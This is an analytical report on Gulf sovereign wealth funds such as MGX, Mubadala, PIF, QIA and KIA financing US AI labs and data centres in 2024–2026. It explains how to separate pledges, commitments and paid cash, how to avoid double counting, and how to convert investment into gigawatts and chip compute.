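# Gulf sovereign wealth in US AI infrastructure and the race to AGI

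## The funds, the AI companies and the race they are financing

State-owned investment funds from the Gulf are among the major outside investors in American artificial intelligence (AI). Funds from the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait have between them bought stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which train some of the world's most capable AI models, and helped pay for data centres. The AI companies are trying to build systems that match skilled people at nearly all intellectual work. Many people describe this effort as a race between the United States and China.

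A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund, usually built from oil, gas or trade surpluses. It answers only to its government, whereas a public pension fund also answers to the people whose savings it holds. A sovereign fund is therefore freer to wait decades for a return, or to accept a lower one for political reasons. Rozanov, who set out a definition of these funds in 2005, holds that no typical one exists, since they differ in structure, aims, time horizon and openness. In *Understanding the Santiago Principles*, an essay on the funds' voluntary code of conduct, Das puts their assets at about 12% of world GDP, up from 3–4% when the funds drafted the code. Gulf funds manage over $5 trillion, according to an estimate in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026).

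### The investors

MGX, from Abu Dhabi, the UAE's capital emirate, has been the most active Gulf investor in the large American AI companies. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi conceived MGX in 2023, soon after ChatGPT launched. Abu Dhabi announced it in March 2024, with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, a deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and a brother of the country's president.

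Sources differ on whether MGX is a sovereign wealth fund. The National's *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (2026) calls it a "private investment firm", while Ya Libnan's *UAE's MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026) uses the sovereign label. Both are partly right. The state backs MGX, but the fund it closed in July 2026 also took money from investors in North America, Asia and Europe, as well as the Gulf, so the money MGX invests is not all Gulf state money. Dina (2026), in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*, likens MGX to a global asset manager.

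Mubadala is a sovereign fund wholly owned by the Government of Abu Dhabi, according to its *Santiago Principles Self-Assessment* (2022). Its chairman is Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a UAE vice president and brother of the president. The fund managed $385 billion at the end of 2025. The Circuit's *Mubadala's assets under management grow 17% to $385B* (2026) reported that 44% of Mubadala's investments that year went to the United States and 25% to the UAE.

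G42, which Sheikh Tahnoon formed in 2018, is an AI company rather than a fund. It trains language models, builds applications and owns data centres. It once had close ties to Chinese technology firms. Alexander writes that from late 2023 it removed Chinese equipment from its data centres and gave up holdings such as its stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Powers (2026), in *Nvidia in the Gulf*, a critical essay on the region's alliance with Silicon Valley, calls the break with China partial. Powers adds that the ByteDance stake went to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi vehicle linked to Sheikh Tahnoon.

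These three investors look separate on paper and overlap heavily in practice. According to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX second board meeting*, Mubadala's chief executive, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, is MGX's vice chairman, and G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has a seat on the same board. Al Mubarak also sits on G42's board and serves as the UAE president's special envoy to China, as the Milken Institute's *Khaldoon Khalifa Al Mubarak* records. Anyone who treats the three as independent investors reaching independent judgements about AI will overestimate how many people are deciding. (Abu Dhabi has other funds too, including the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, its largest, and L'imad, its newest.)

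Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF), which Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs, has a much wider remit. PIF (2026) names AI as one theme for its foreign investments through 2030, alongside energy transition, advanced manufacturing, and sports and entertainment. The crown prince launched PIF's dedicated AI company, Humain, in May 2025. Humain builds data centres, sells cloud computing and develops an Arabic language model, ALLaM. The state oil company, Aramco, has since taken a 49% share, and PIF keeps 51% (Abdel Azim, 2026, *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*).

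The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), Qatar's state fund, has invested in Anthropic and xAI, and in December 2025 it launched an AI infrastructure company called Qai. The Kuwait Investment Authority (KIA), Kuwait's state fund, has tended to invest in data centers and power rather than AI models. It joined MGX in the consortium that bought Aligned Data Centers, a large American operator, and was a founding investor in an AI infrastructure fund run by the Canadian firm Brookfield. Kuwait's government had no national AI strategy until 2024.

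### Why these states want AI

The governments say they are investing to diversify. Their revenue depends on oil and gas, which are finite and volatile in price, and they want another source of income before they need one. UAE Embassy (2024) describes the country's course as a move "from oil and gas to data and 'compute'".

Alexander adds reasons specific to the region. Data centres need a lot of electricity, which Gulf states can generate cheaply from gas and sunlight, so AI gives them a new way to sell energy. Gulf states also rely on migrants, who hold most private-sector jobs, from 78% in Oman to 99% in Qatar. If AI takes those jobs, many of the workers will have to leave the country. Gulf rulers therefore have less to fear from automation than politicians whose voters would lose their jobs, although many Gulf citizens do clerical government work that is also easy to automate.

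Powers proposes a more political motive. In this account, the ruling families support an industry on which the American economy and military depend, and expect Washington to support their hold on power in return. Powers notes that a large Saudi purchase of AI chips followed a new defence agreement with the United States. That sequence fits the theory, but the two governments could also have been settling several matters at once. It is easier to show that AI investment and security policy are connected in the UAE, since the same man oversees both.

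A fund's motive affects what it does when returns disappoint. In *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda (2025) argue that Gulf governments can direct capital against market signals for years. Their Gulf example is Neom, a planned desert city that PIF kept financing while private investors held back. Such a fund might stay in AI after commercial investors had left, but it might also withdraw before them if its government needed the money at home. AGSI's *The Domestic Considerations of Gulf Sovereign Wealth Funds*, an October 2026 analysis, finds that this pressure to spend at home grew during the Iran war, most clearly at PIF, though the trend began before the fighting.

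### What the companies are building

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Forecasts vary with the definition used. Alexander reports that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of human-level AGI by 2030, and that this was more conservative than the view of the other speaker on stage, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Both men run frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. OpenAI and xAI are also frontier labs, and xAI now belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX.

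These labs spend most of their investors' money on compute, the computing power needed to train and run models. It comes mainly from specialised chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. To train a model, tens of thousands of linked chips process huge quantities of text and other data for weeks or months, adjusting billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs improve. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference. Training and inference overlap somewhat, because labs also run models to produce training data and do research.

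A training run can take place anywhere with enough chips and power, since no user is waiting for a reply. Inference for uses such as live translation benefits from being close to the user, and the Gulf lies on the cable routes between Europe, Asia and Africa. Alexander expects the balance of the world's compute to shift towards inference, and the American company Luma AI has said it will move some of its inference to Saudi Arabia. Gulf sites could also be used for training, and Powers expects xAI to train models there. A new data centre in Riyadh or Abu Dhabi may therefore help a lab build a better model, or may only help it serve more customers.

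The industry measures AI data centres by the electricity they draw, usually in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts. It does this because chips change every year or two, which makes chip counts hard to compare over time, and because power is often the hardest thing for builders to get. The UAE's only nuclear plant, Barakah, generates 5.6 GW, and the data centre campus planned for Abu Dhabi would need 5 GW.

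Gigawatt figures are still hard to compare. Alexander cites two estimates of the world's current AI capacity, 44 GW from the consultancy McKinsey and 15 GW from Brookfield, and suspects that they partly measure different things. A single site's size can also mean either the total power it draws or the power that reaches its computers. Gulf data centres on average draw 1.8 watts for every watt that reaches the computers, with much of the rest going to cooling. At that ratio a 1 GW site has about 0.56 GW for computing, compared with 0.65 GW at the world average of 1.54. New AI sites with liquid cooling should do better than either average, but it still matters whether an announcement gives total power or computing power.

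### What "winning" has meant

People who talk about winning the AI race mean at least three different things. The simplest is being first to some threshold of capability, usually AGI, as in comparisons with the space race. There is one serious argument for this view. AI systems now do much of the programming at the labs, so better AI speeds up the development of still better AI, and whoever crosses the threshold first might pull away from everyone else. But being first would be worth much less if rivals could copy the result within a few months.

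A second meaning of winning is staying ahead year after year, with the chips and power stations to do so. Kalra and colleagues write mainly about this meaning. They point out that the United States led in early 2025 but could lose its position if it cannot add electricity fast enough, because the location of the power supply will influence where people develop, own and control AGI.

The third is the widest use of AI. Kalra and colleagues also expect competitiveness to depend both on who builds AI and on who adapts, governs and uses it well. Powers similarly interprets the Trump administration's policy as an attempt to fill other countries' markets with American technology and so keep those countries dependent on it.

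A claim that Gulf money helps America win the AI race is unclear unless it specifies whether winning means having the most widely used AI, reaching AGI first or keeping a lasting lead, because one investment can affect each goal differently. Suppose an American company runs a 1 GW data centre in Abu Dhabi that answers queries from customers in India and Africa. The data centre clearly widens the use of American AI. It does little to bring AGI sooner, and might delay it slightly if the same chips would otherwise have trained models in Texas. Its effect on a lasting lead depends on whether China can get access to the chips or the models.

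### How the money arrived

Gulf investment in American technology predates the AI boom. By the late 2010s, according to Powers, Saudi Arabia had become the largest single source of investment in startups around San Francisco. Saudi agents' murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018 interrupted the relationship only briefly. The UAE appointed the world's first minister for AI in 2017. In June 2023, the White House arranged meetings between Sheikh Tahnoon and senior executives from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI.

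MGX followed in March 2024. That month, Mubadala bought shares in Anthropic from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and in October MGX invested in OpenAI.

In January 2025 OpenAI and partners including MGX announced Stargate, a plan to build a very large set of data centres in the United States. In May President Trump visited Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE with technology executives. The visit led to promises of Gulf investment in America, plans for American-backed data centres in the Gulf, and looser limits on advanced chip sales to the region. QIA invested in Anthropic in September.

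The funding rounds of 2026 were far larger. According to Ya Libnan, MGX took part in xAI's round in January, co-led Anthropic's in February and OpenAI's in March, and joined Anthropic's next round in May. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, between Anthropic's first round and OpenAI's, and Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain in response. The war was still going on in October. SpaceX, which already owned xAI, offered shares to the public in June, and Wallstreetcn (2026), a Chinese financial news site, reported that Saudi, Qatari and Kuwaiti state funds were investing billions of dollars in the offering. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had also filed confidentially for stock market listings.

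### The question the money raises

Gulf money may change who reaches advanced AI, when they reach it, and how safely. Amodei had objected on ethical grounds to working with undemocratic states on AI, but when Anthropic decided in 2025 to seek Gulf investment, he told staff that without the region's capital "it is substantially harder to stay on the frontier". As a chief executive defending an unpopular decision, he had reason to stress how necessary it was. Other money was also plentiful. AI companies raised $416.6 billion from investors of every kind in the first half of 2026. Judging the effect of Gulf money therefore requires comparing what happened with the counterfactual in which the Gulf funds stayed away.

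The first step is to count the money, separating pledges, which only state an intention, from commitments, which bind the investor, and cash already paid, the only one of the three that can have bought chips. The next is to subtract what other investors would have supplied and convert the rest into compute. Ownership has to be examined separately, because a shareholder may get votes and information or only a financial return. The data centres in the Gulf also need separate treatment, because the issue there is who controls the chips. Governments can change all of these answers, Washington through export controls (the rules on which chips may go to which countries) and reviews of foreign investment, and Beijing through what it spends and permits at home. The next step is to estimate the capability gap, the number of months by which one country's best models trail the other's. That estimate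 makes it possible to model how more money would affect the gap and the time labs have to make their systems safe.

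## Counting the money: pledges, commitments and cash

Published figures for Gulf investment in American AI range from tens of millions of dollars to trillions, and they measure different things. The largest are promises between governments. Next are the commitments that funds have collected from investors, then the totals of funding rounds shared by many investors, and finally the amounts that a Gulf state itself paid, which the parties rarely publish.

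### What the governments promised

Three Gulf governments made large pledges to the Trump administration in 2025. The White House announced in March that the UAE would invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Saudi Arabia offered $600 billion in January, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman raised the figure to almost $1 trillion in November. Qatar signed an agreement in May that the White House valued at at least $1.2 trillion. The three pledges total about $3.6 trillion, or roughly 70% of the assets Gulf funds manage.

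These sums are not specific to AI, and they include trade as well as investment. The original Saudi offer covered both over four years, and the Qatari figure describes "economic exchange", which includes ordinary purchases such as airliners. None of the promises binds a particular fund to buy a particular asset, and governments can count deals they would have made anyway.

The best available measure of delivery is the count of completed deals kept by Global SWF, a consultancy that tracks sovereign funds. Semafor's *Gulf sovereign funds on track for record year* (2026) reports that the funds invested a record $53.9 billion across 108 transactions in the first half of 2026, almost half of it in the United States. That puts a little under $27 billion in American assets of every kind, including AI. Global SWF forecasts $136 billion for the whole year, according to *Gulf SWFs on track for major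 investments despite war* (Martin, 2026), which would require the funds to invest about 50% more in the second half than in the first. Mubadala had invested the most by early October, at $26.2 billion.

The UAE's promise averages $140 billion a year, more than the $136 billion that Global SWF expects all the Gulf funds to invest worldwide in 2026. Adding the original Saudi offer raises the average to $290 billion a year, over four times what the United States would receive if it gets half of that $136 billion. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because state companies and private firms can also help meet the promises, as can trade in the Saudi case, but the gap is too large for these to explain all of it.

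Fortune (2026) reported that the five biggest-spending Gulf funds invested almost $26 billion in March, April and May, a faster average pace than in the five years before the Iran war. Many people had expected the war to widen the gap between pledges and cash. In March, DW's *No more big spenders* (2026) suggested that the Gulf states might spend their money closer to home, and Mills, Uppal and Maccioni reported that a review of how the region uses its $5 trillion had already begun. The faster spending is reassuring about deals already in progress, but it is weaker evidence about decade-long pledges, which a government short of cash can let lapse without breaking any contract.

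### Whose money MGX invests

Chowdhry's *MGX Confirms Fund I Closes At $49 Billion* reports that MGX's first fund closed with $49 billion "in total commitments", against a target of $45 billion. Investors in this type of fund contract to provide up to a certain amount, and the manager calls for the money as it finds things to buy. The $49 billion is therefore the most that investors must provide, and it does not show how much any AI company has received.

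Some of the money in MGX's $49 billion AI fund will never reach an American AI company. The fund had invested in 14 companies by the time it finished raising money. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target* lists OpenAI, SpaceX and the data centre operator Vantage among them, but also the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, TikTok, and Khazna, which runs data centres in the UAE.

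The money also does not all come from the Gulf. The Gulf backers include other sovereign funds, according to Dina, but MGX has not published how much they provided or how much came from outside the region. If investors from outside the Gulf provided 40% of the fund, a $1 billion investment from it would contain $600 million of Gulf money, and counting the full $1 billion would overstate the Gulf's contribution by two-thirds.

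Double counting is a separate risk, because other Gulf funds are among the investors. If one of them commits $2 billion to MGX, and MGX uses that money to buy OpenAI shares, anyone who adds up both funds' investments will count the $2 billion twice.

It is easy to count the same money more than once in Abu Dhabi's own figures. In September 2026 Abu Dhabi Global Market, the emirate's financial centre, announced more than $100 billion in "AI-focused capital". *Is Abu Dhabi's $100bn AI capital held or deployed?* (Dina, 2026) points out that the announcement described the sum both as deployed by institutions in the centre and as held by them. Deployed capital has been spent, whereas held capital may not have been invested yet. Nearly half of the total was MGX's $49 billion fund, and the category also included a reinsurance agreement. The $49 billion therefore appears in both MGX's announcement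 and the financial centre's, and the part already invested appears a third time in the funding rounds it helped to pay for.

A separate $100 billion figure causes more confusion. Bloomberg reported in February that MGX was aiming for more than $100 billion in assets under management, which go up whenever the companies MGX owns rise in value, even if MGX invests nothing.

### Shares in the labs

A fund can buy new shares from a company or existing shares from another investor, but only new shares bring the company money. When Mubadala bought Anthropic shares from FTX in 2024, the payment went to the bankrupt exchange. Hussain Sajwani, the chairman of the Dubai property developer DAMAC, also bought Anthropic shares from FTX. According to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*, he paid $50 million for shares he now values at about $3 billion. The $3 billion should not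 be counted as Gulf state funding for AI, because Sajwani is a private investor and Anthropic received none of the $50 million.

The main purchases of new shares took place in the funding rounds below. Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* gives the fullest list of MGX's deals, and Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* covers QIA's. TRENDS MENA reports MGX's first investment in OpenAI, in October 2024.

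| Round | Total raised, from all investors | Gulf investors | Public information on the Gulf amount | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, October 2024 | $6.6 billion | MGX | None | TRENDS MENA |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | $13 billion | QIA | None | Zawya |
| xAI, January 2026 | $20 billion | MGX, QIA, Humain | Humain: $3 billion | Varghese for MGX |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $30 billion | MGX (co-lead), QIA | None | Varghese, Zawya |
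| OpenAI, March 2026 | $122 billion | MGX (co-lead) | At most $12 billion | Varghese |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $65 billion | MGX, QIA | None | Varghese, Zawya |

The four rounds of 2026 add up to $237 billion, and the commonest mistake in this subject is to treat sums like that as Gulf money because a Gulf fund took part. OpenAI's round shows how far off that can be. MGX co-led it, in what was its fifth follow-on investment in the company. But OpenAI had announced in February that Amazon would put in $50 billion and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each. That left $12 billion for everyone else, so MGX cannot have supplied more than a tenth of the round. (Even the $122 billion was not all cash at the time, because $35 billion of Amazon's share depended on conditions that OpenAI had yet to meet.)

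Saudi Arabia's investment in xAI is one of the few with a published amount. Humain, the AI company that PIF controls, announced in February 2026 that it had invested $3 billion in xAI's January round, 15% of the total. When SpaceX bought xAI, Humain's holding became SpaceX shares.

The purchase also makes later Gulf investments harder to classify. SpaceX raised about $85.7 billion when it went public, according to the Emirati newspaper البيان's *طحنون بن زايد يترأس الاجتماع الثالث لمجلس إدارة «إم جي إكس»* (2026). The company launches rockets, sells satellite internet, runs xAI and rents out computing capacity. A Gulf fund that bought shares in the offering was paying for all of these businesses, so only part of its money counts as AI investment. It is best to list such purchases separately rather than guess the proportion.

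### Anthropic's listing and MGX's $20 billion gain

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, according to the Chinese outlet 界面's *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026). The banks handling the sale had an option to sell more, which could take the total to $93.5 billion. Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares privately at the same time, so it raised over $107 billion in all, not counting that option.

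The Gulf funds had no part in the private sale. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026) reports that all seven buyers were technology companies. MGX bought more shares in the public offering, according to Varghese, but has not disclosed how many. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the offering, also provided for existing shareholders to sell some of their own shares, and Anthropic receives nothing from those sales.

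The shares closed their first day at $97.17. An MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that the firm had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion at this price. That makes MGX one of Anthropic's largest institutional investors, excluding the founders and strategic partners. The partners hold far more. Amazon and Google together own 28% of the company, worth over $300 billion at the offer price (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). Two venture capital firms, Menlo and Lightspeed, each have about $25 billion of shares (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*).

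The $20 billion is a paper gain, the difference between what MGX paid for its Anthropic shares and what they would now fetch. Anthropic did not receive it and cannot buy chips with it. The relevant figure here is the amount MGX paid, which can be roughly estimated from the gain.

When MGX co-led the February round, investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion. After a week of trading it was worth $1.6 trillion, 4.2 times as much. Each share rose less because Anthropic had issued new shares in May and November. Allowing for those issues, a February share was worth about 3.7 times its purchase price, a gain of $2.70 on each dollar invested. If MGX had bought its whole stake in February, a $20 billion gain would imply an outlay of about $7.4 billion. Any shares it bought earlier at lower prices would reduce that estimate, and any it bought in May or November would raise it. The outlay could well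 exceed $10 billion if MGX bought heavily in May. An estimate of this kind is still a better measure of what MGX invested than the $20 billion gain.

Share prices can mislead as well. Anthropic's value rose by more than half between May and the end of the first week's trading, even though its share price fell from $589.01 in the May round, as listed in Forge's *Anthropic stock*, to an offer price of $83 six months later. That drop looks like an 86% loss for investors, but Anthropic had many more shares by then, each representing a smaller slice of the company. Company valuations are safer to compare than share prices unless one knows how the shares were divided.

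The count will also need to include money coming out. MGX's board met in October and, according to Al Bayan, discussed using some of its holdings to provide cash to early investors. If MGX sells Anthropic shares on the stock exchange, its net investment in AI will fall, but Anthropic will keep whatever MGX originally paid for new shares.

A lab may not yet have spent even the money it has received. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand before the listing. On the estimate above, MGX would have supplied around 5% of the $141 billion, and most of that contribution was, in effect, still on hand.

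### Data centres, where most of the money is borrowed

Data centre projects usually combine equity, which is the owners' money, with a larger amount of debt. Lenders are repaid with interest and do not normally own the site. Headline figures tend to add the two together, so a Gulf fund that provides part of the equity can appear to have invested several times more than it did.

In September 2024 MGX joined the asset manager BlackRock, its subsidiary Global Infrastructure Partners and Microsoft in a partnership to build data centres and power supplies, now called the AI Infrastructure Partnership. BlackRock (2024) advertised "$100 billion investment potential", of which the partners planned to raise $30 billion as equity and borrow the rest. BlackRock later announced that KIA had also joined. The two Gulf funds therefore share the planned $30 billion in equity with several other investors,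 so crediting each fund with the partnership's full size would overstate its contribution and count the same money twice.

The partnership's largest purchase so far is Aligned Data Centers, which it bought with MGX and Global Infrastructure Partners for roughly $40 billion (Quartz (2026)). MGX is both a direct buyer and a member of the partnership. The price is an enterprise value, which includes Aligned's existing debt. Most of the cash went to Aligned's previous owners for a business that already had data centres and plans for more. Varghese reports that MGX and its partners have since completed the purchase and committed another $5 billion to expand the company. Only the $5 billion clearly pays for new construction, and MGX's share of it is not public.

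KIA's investment in Brookfield's AI infrastructure fund was also much smaller than the headline figure. Weil, the law firm that advised Brookfield, says the fund will acquire up to $100 billion of assets, partly with loans and money from co-investors. The fund aims to raise $10 billion of equity. At its first closing it had $5 billion, from investors that included Brookfield itself, Nvidia and KIA, so KIA committed less than 5% of the $100 billion.

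Kuwait's other large venture is Helix Digital Infrastructure, which KIA launched in 2026 with Nvidia, the investment firm KKR and the American power producer Vistra. The Middle East Observer's *Kuwait Joins Global Race to Finance AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the backers have together committed more than $10 billion. The company will spend that money over years.

In January 2025 OpenAI announced that Stargate, a new venture, intended to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. It named SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX as the first equity investors and made SoftBank responsible for the financing, but did not say how much MGX would invest. At the first site, in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl paid for the buildings largely with bank loans.

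Stargate can also cause a subtler kind of double counting, because OpenAI is one of its investors and MGX is an investor in OpenAI. If OpenAI spends MGX's money on Stargate, the same dollars can appear as MGX's investment in a lab and again as part of a data centre project. Analysts can avoid this by recording the money only when it leaves the Gulf fund and ignoring later transfers between companies that the fund partly owns.

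Anthropic raised part of its money through notes, which are loans that convert into shares. Mowshowitz explains that the company's reported $80 billion loss came mainly from revaluing these notes as its share price rose. An investor's notes belong in the ledger once, at the amount the investor lent.

### Bounding an undisclosed cheque

The Gulf amount is unknown for most rounds, but one can usually narrow it down. For example, MGX and QIA both joined Anthropic's $65 billion round of May 2026 without saying how much they paid. The announcement published by GIC, Singapore's sovereign fund, lists six co-leads, including GIC, and 18 other "significant investors", including MGX but not QIA (GIC, 2026).

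The $65 billion included $15 billion that investors had committed earlier. Assuming none of that $15 billion came from the Gulf, subtracting it leaves $50 billion.

For an upper bound, suppose that each of the six co-leads paid at least as much as MGX. MGX's cheque is then largest if all seven paid the same and nobody else paid anything:

$50 billion ÷ 7 = $7.1 billion

That is 11% of the round. Including QIA does not raise the limit. QIA was not on the list of 18 significant investors, so presumably each of them invested at least as much as QIA did. For every dollar QIA invested, the 17 significant investors other than MGX would have invested at least $17 in total, which leaves less for MGX.

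The weak point is the assumption that co-leads pay more. Titles partly reflect who negotiated the terms, and MGX was a co-lead in OpenAI's March round although Amazon contributed at least four times as much as MGX can have paid. Global SWF's spending figures provide a check that does not depend on titles. Its five biggest Gulf spenders between March and May were PIF, Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, L'imad and QIA, which together spent almost $26 billion. The smallest spender of the five cannot have invested more than a fifth of that, or $5.2 billion. MGX was not in the top five, so it should have invested less than $5.2 billion in those three months, including its contributions to both the OpenAI and Anthropic rounds. This limit is tighter, but it holds only if Global SWF treats MGX as a separate fund, rather than counting its deals under Mubadala or leaving them out.

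MGX's investment in the $65 billion May round is only certain to have been above zero, but the listing gives a more useful lower bound. A gain cannot be larger than the holding that produced it, so MGX must have owned at least $20 billion of Anthropic shares in November, or about 1.25% of a company worth $1.6 trillion. Keeping a 1.25% stake from shrinking in the May round would have meant buying 1.25% of the new shares, at a cost of about $0.8 billion. That is a plausible minimum, though MGX may have let its stake shrink in May and made up the difference in November.

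The estimate for MGX is therefore roughly $0.8 billion to $7.1 billion, or 1% to 11% of the round. Counting the full $65 billion as Gulf money would overstate the Gulf share at least ninefold.

The same approach gives an upper limit for all four 2026 rounds together. Gulf funds put a little under $27 billion into the United States in the first half of the year. If every dollar had gone into those rounds, it would have made up 11% of the $237 billion they raised, and about 6% of the $416.6 billion AI companies raised from all investors in the same months. The real shares must be lower, because the funds bought other American assets too. The main uncertainty is again whether Global SWF counted MGX. If it didn't, adding the most MGX could have paid in OpenAI's round ($12 billion) and Anthropic's May round ($7.1 billion) would raise the limit to about $46 billion, or about a fifth of the four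 rounds, not counting anything MGX paid in January and February.

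## Working out how much computing power the money adds

The computing power a Gulf investment buys depends on the cost of a gigawatt of data centre capacity, the number and speed of the chips inside, and the construction time. Each of these has published estimates, though the cost estimates differ by a factor of two.

### What a gigawatt costs

The lowest current figure comes from *Methodology*, which explains how the research group Epoch AI estimates the size and cost of data centres. It gives $38 billion per gigawatt of server power: $26 billion for servers and networking, and $12 billion for land, buildings and power connections. The cost per gigawatt of total site power is lower, at about $30 billion, because cooling and other overheads use some of the power, so each gigawatt supports fewer servers. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, was $44 billion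 per gigawatt of server power.

The research firm Bernstein estimates that AI infrastructure costs $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion per gigawatt of total site power, according to Eastmoney's *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026). The cheapest design uses OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeño, and the most expensive uses Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest system. The range is narrow because cheaper systems tend to use less power, so a gigawatt site holds more of them. One of Google's systems costs less than 40% as much as a Rubin rack (a cabinet of 72 linked chips), but a gigawatt site holds 9,783 of them, compared with 3,557 Rubin racks.

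In June, Bernstein had estimated that a Rubin site would cost $47 billion, as Wallstreetcn reported. By October it had cut its estimate of the price of a rack from $9.1 million to $7.52 million, partly because it expected cheaper memory. In *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, Mujtaba attributes the June figure to the chairman of Foxconn, which assembles servers. Foxconn's version has the same 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each, so it probably repeats Bernstein's calculation and should not count as a second estimate.

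Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, gave the highest figure, $60 billion, on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) in August. He has since resigned, according to *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026). Huang said Nvidia could earn $40 billion of the $60 billion, up from $25 billion with its previous generation of chips. Earning $40 billion depends on the customer also buying Nvidia's general-purpose processors, several kinds of networking and an add-on chip for fast replies. Huang was telling investors how much Nvidia could sell, so he had an incentive to give a high number, but Nvidia knows its own prices and had already arranged to raise them.

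| Estimate | Date | Cost per gigawatt of total site power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | December 2026 | about $30 billion |
| Bernstein, via Eastmoney | October 2026 | $34.6–39.5 billion |
| Bernstein, via Wallstreetcn | June 2026 | $47 billion |
| Huang, at Nvidia | August 2026 | $60 billion (did not specify total or computing power) |

A reasonable working figure is $40 billion per gigawatt. At that price, $1 billion buys 25 megawatts (MW, thousandths of a gigawatt), and across the whole range it buys between 17 and 33 MW.

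### From power to operations

Bernstein assumes that 78% of a site's electricity reaches the racks and that each Rubin rack draws 220 kilowatts. That gives the 3,557 racks per gigawatt, or about 256,000 chips. Nvidia told investors that a 4.25 GW campus planned for OpenAI could hold about 1.5 million of its chips, or 353,000 per gigawatt. If the 4.25 GW covers only the power that reaches the computers, the gap narrows but does not close. The lower figure is safer to use.

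Bernstein's June report puts the speed of a Rubin rack at 2,520 petaflops, where a petaflop is a million billion operations per second. Nvidia's published speeds normally assume "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some calculations and doubles the figure. Epoch AI halves such figures because, as far as it knows, most large training runs do not use the shortcut. If Bernstein's number assumes sparsity, as seems likely, a rack delivers 1,260 petaflops without it, or 17.5 per chip. That is almost nine times the speed of Nvidia's older H100, which Epoch uses as its standard unit.

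A gigawatt of Rubin racks therefore works out as follows:

3,557 racks × 1,260 petaflops = 4.5 million petaflops, or about 2.3 million H100s

These are peak speeds, and real workloads fall well short of them. Bernstein's own model of running costs assumes 40% utilisation.

How much computing power the money buys depends heavily on the year a lab spends it. Nvidia's previous generation, Blackwell, delivers 720 petaflops per rack on the same generous measure. At Bernstein's prices, and assuming that land, power and cooling cost the same for both, $1 billion buys the equivalent of about 29,000 H100s with Blackwell or 57,000 with Rubin. Converting a 2025 investment at 2027 prices would therefore make it appear to have bought roughly twice as much computing power as it did.

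### The wait for working capacity

Money for a new site takes years to become computing power. Huang said companies often have to secure land, power and buildings two or three years ahead. Once a building has its roof, Epoch AI assumes by default that it takes another 150 days to fit it out, install the racks and connect the network. Large sites also open in stages. Epoch forecast that the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site would start in March 2026 and the last by September 2027.

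Money that pays for chips in a nearly finished building can add computing power within months. A lab can get computing power even sooner by renting existing capacity, but this usually leaves another customer without it, and the world's total doesn't grow until somebody builds more.

The wait also makes the investment less important, because everyone else keeps building in the meantime. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months. If a lab's total compute grew at that pace, an addition equal to 10% of its compute when the investor signs would equal less than 1% two years later. The addition should therefore be compared with the compute the lab will have when the new capacity starts operating.

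### Renting instead of building

Labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute from cloud companies, so the cost of building a gigawatt can be the wrong rate for converting an investment in a lab's shares into computing power. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a gigawatt of computers costs $8.5 billion a year, with the construction cost spread over the life of the equipment. At that rate, $1 billion covers about 118 MW for one year, whereas the same sum would build 25 MW that lasts for several years. A cloud company would add a profit margin. The yearly cost rises to about $13 billion if the chips stay useful for three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven.

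Not all of a lab's money goes on compute. Nvidia puts the share at roughly 70% for venture capital invested in AI.

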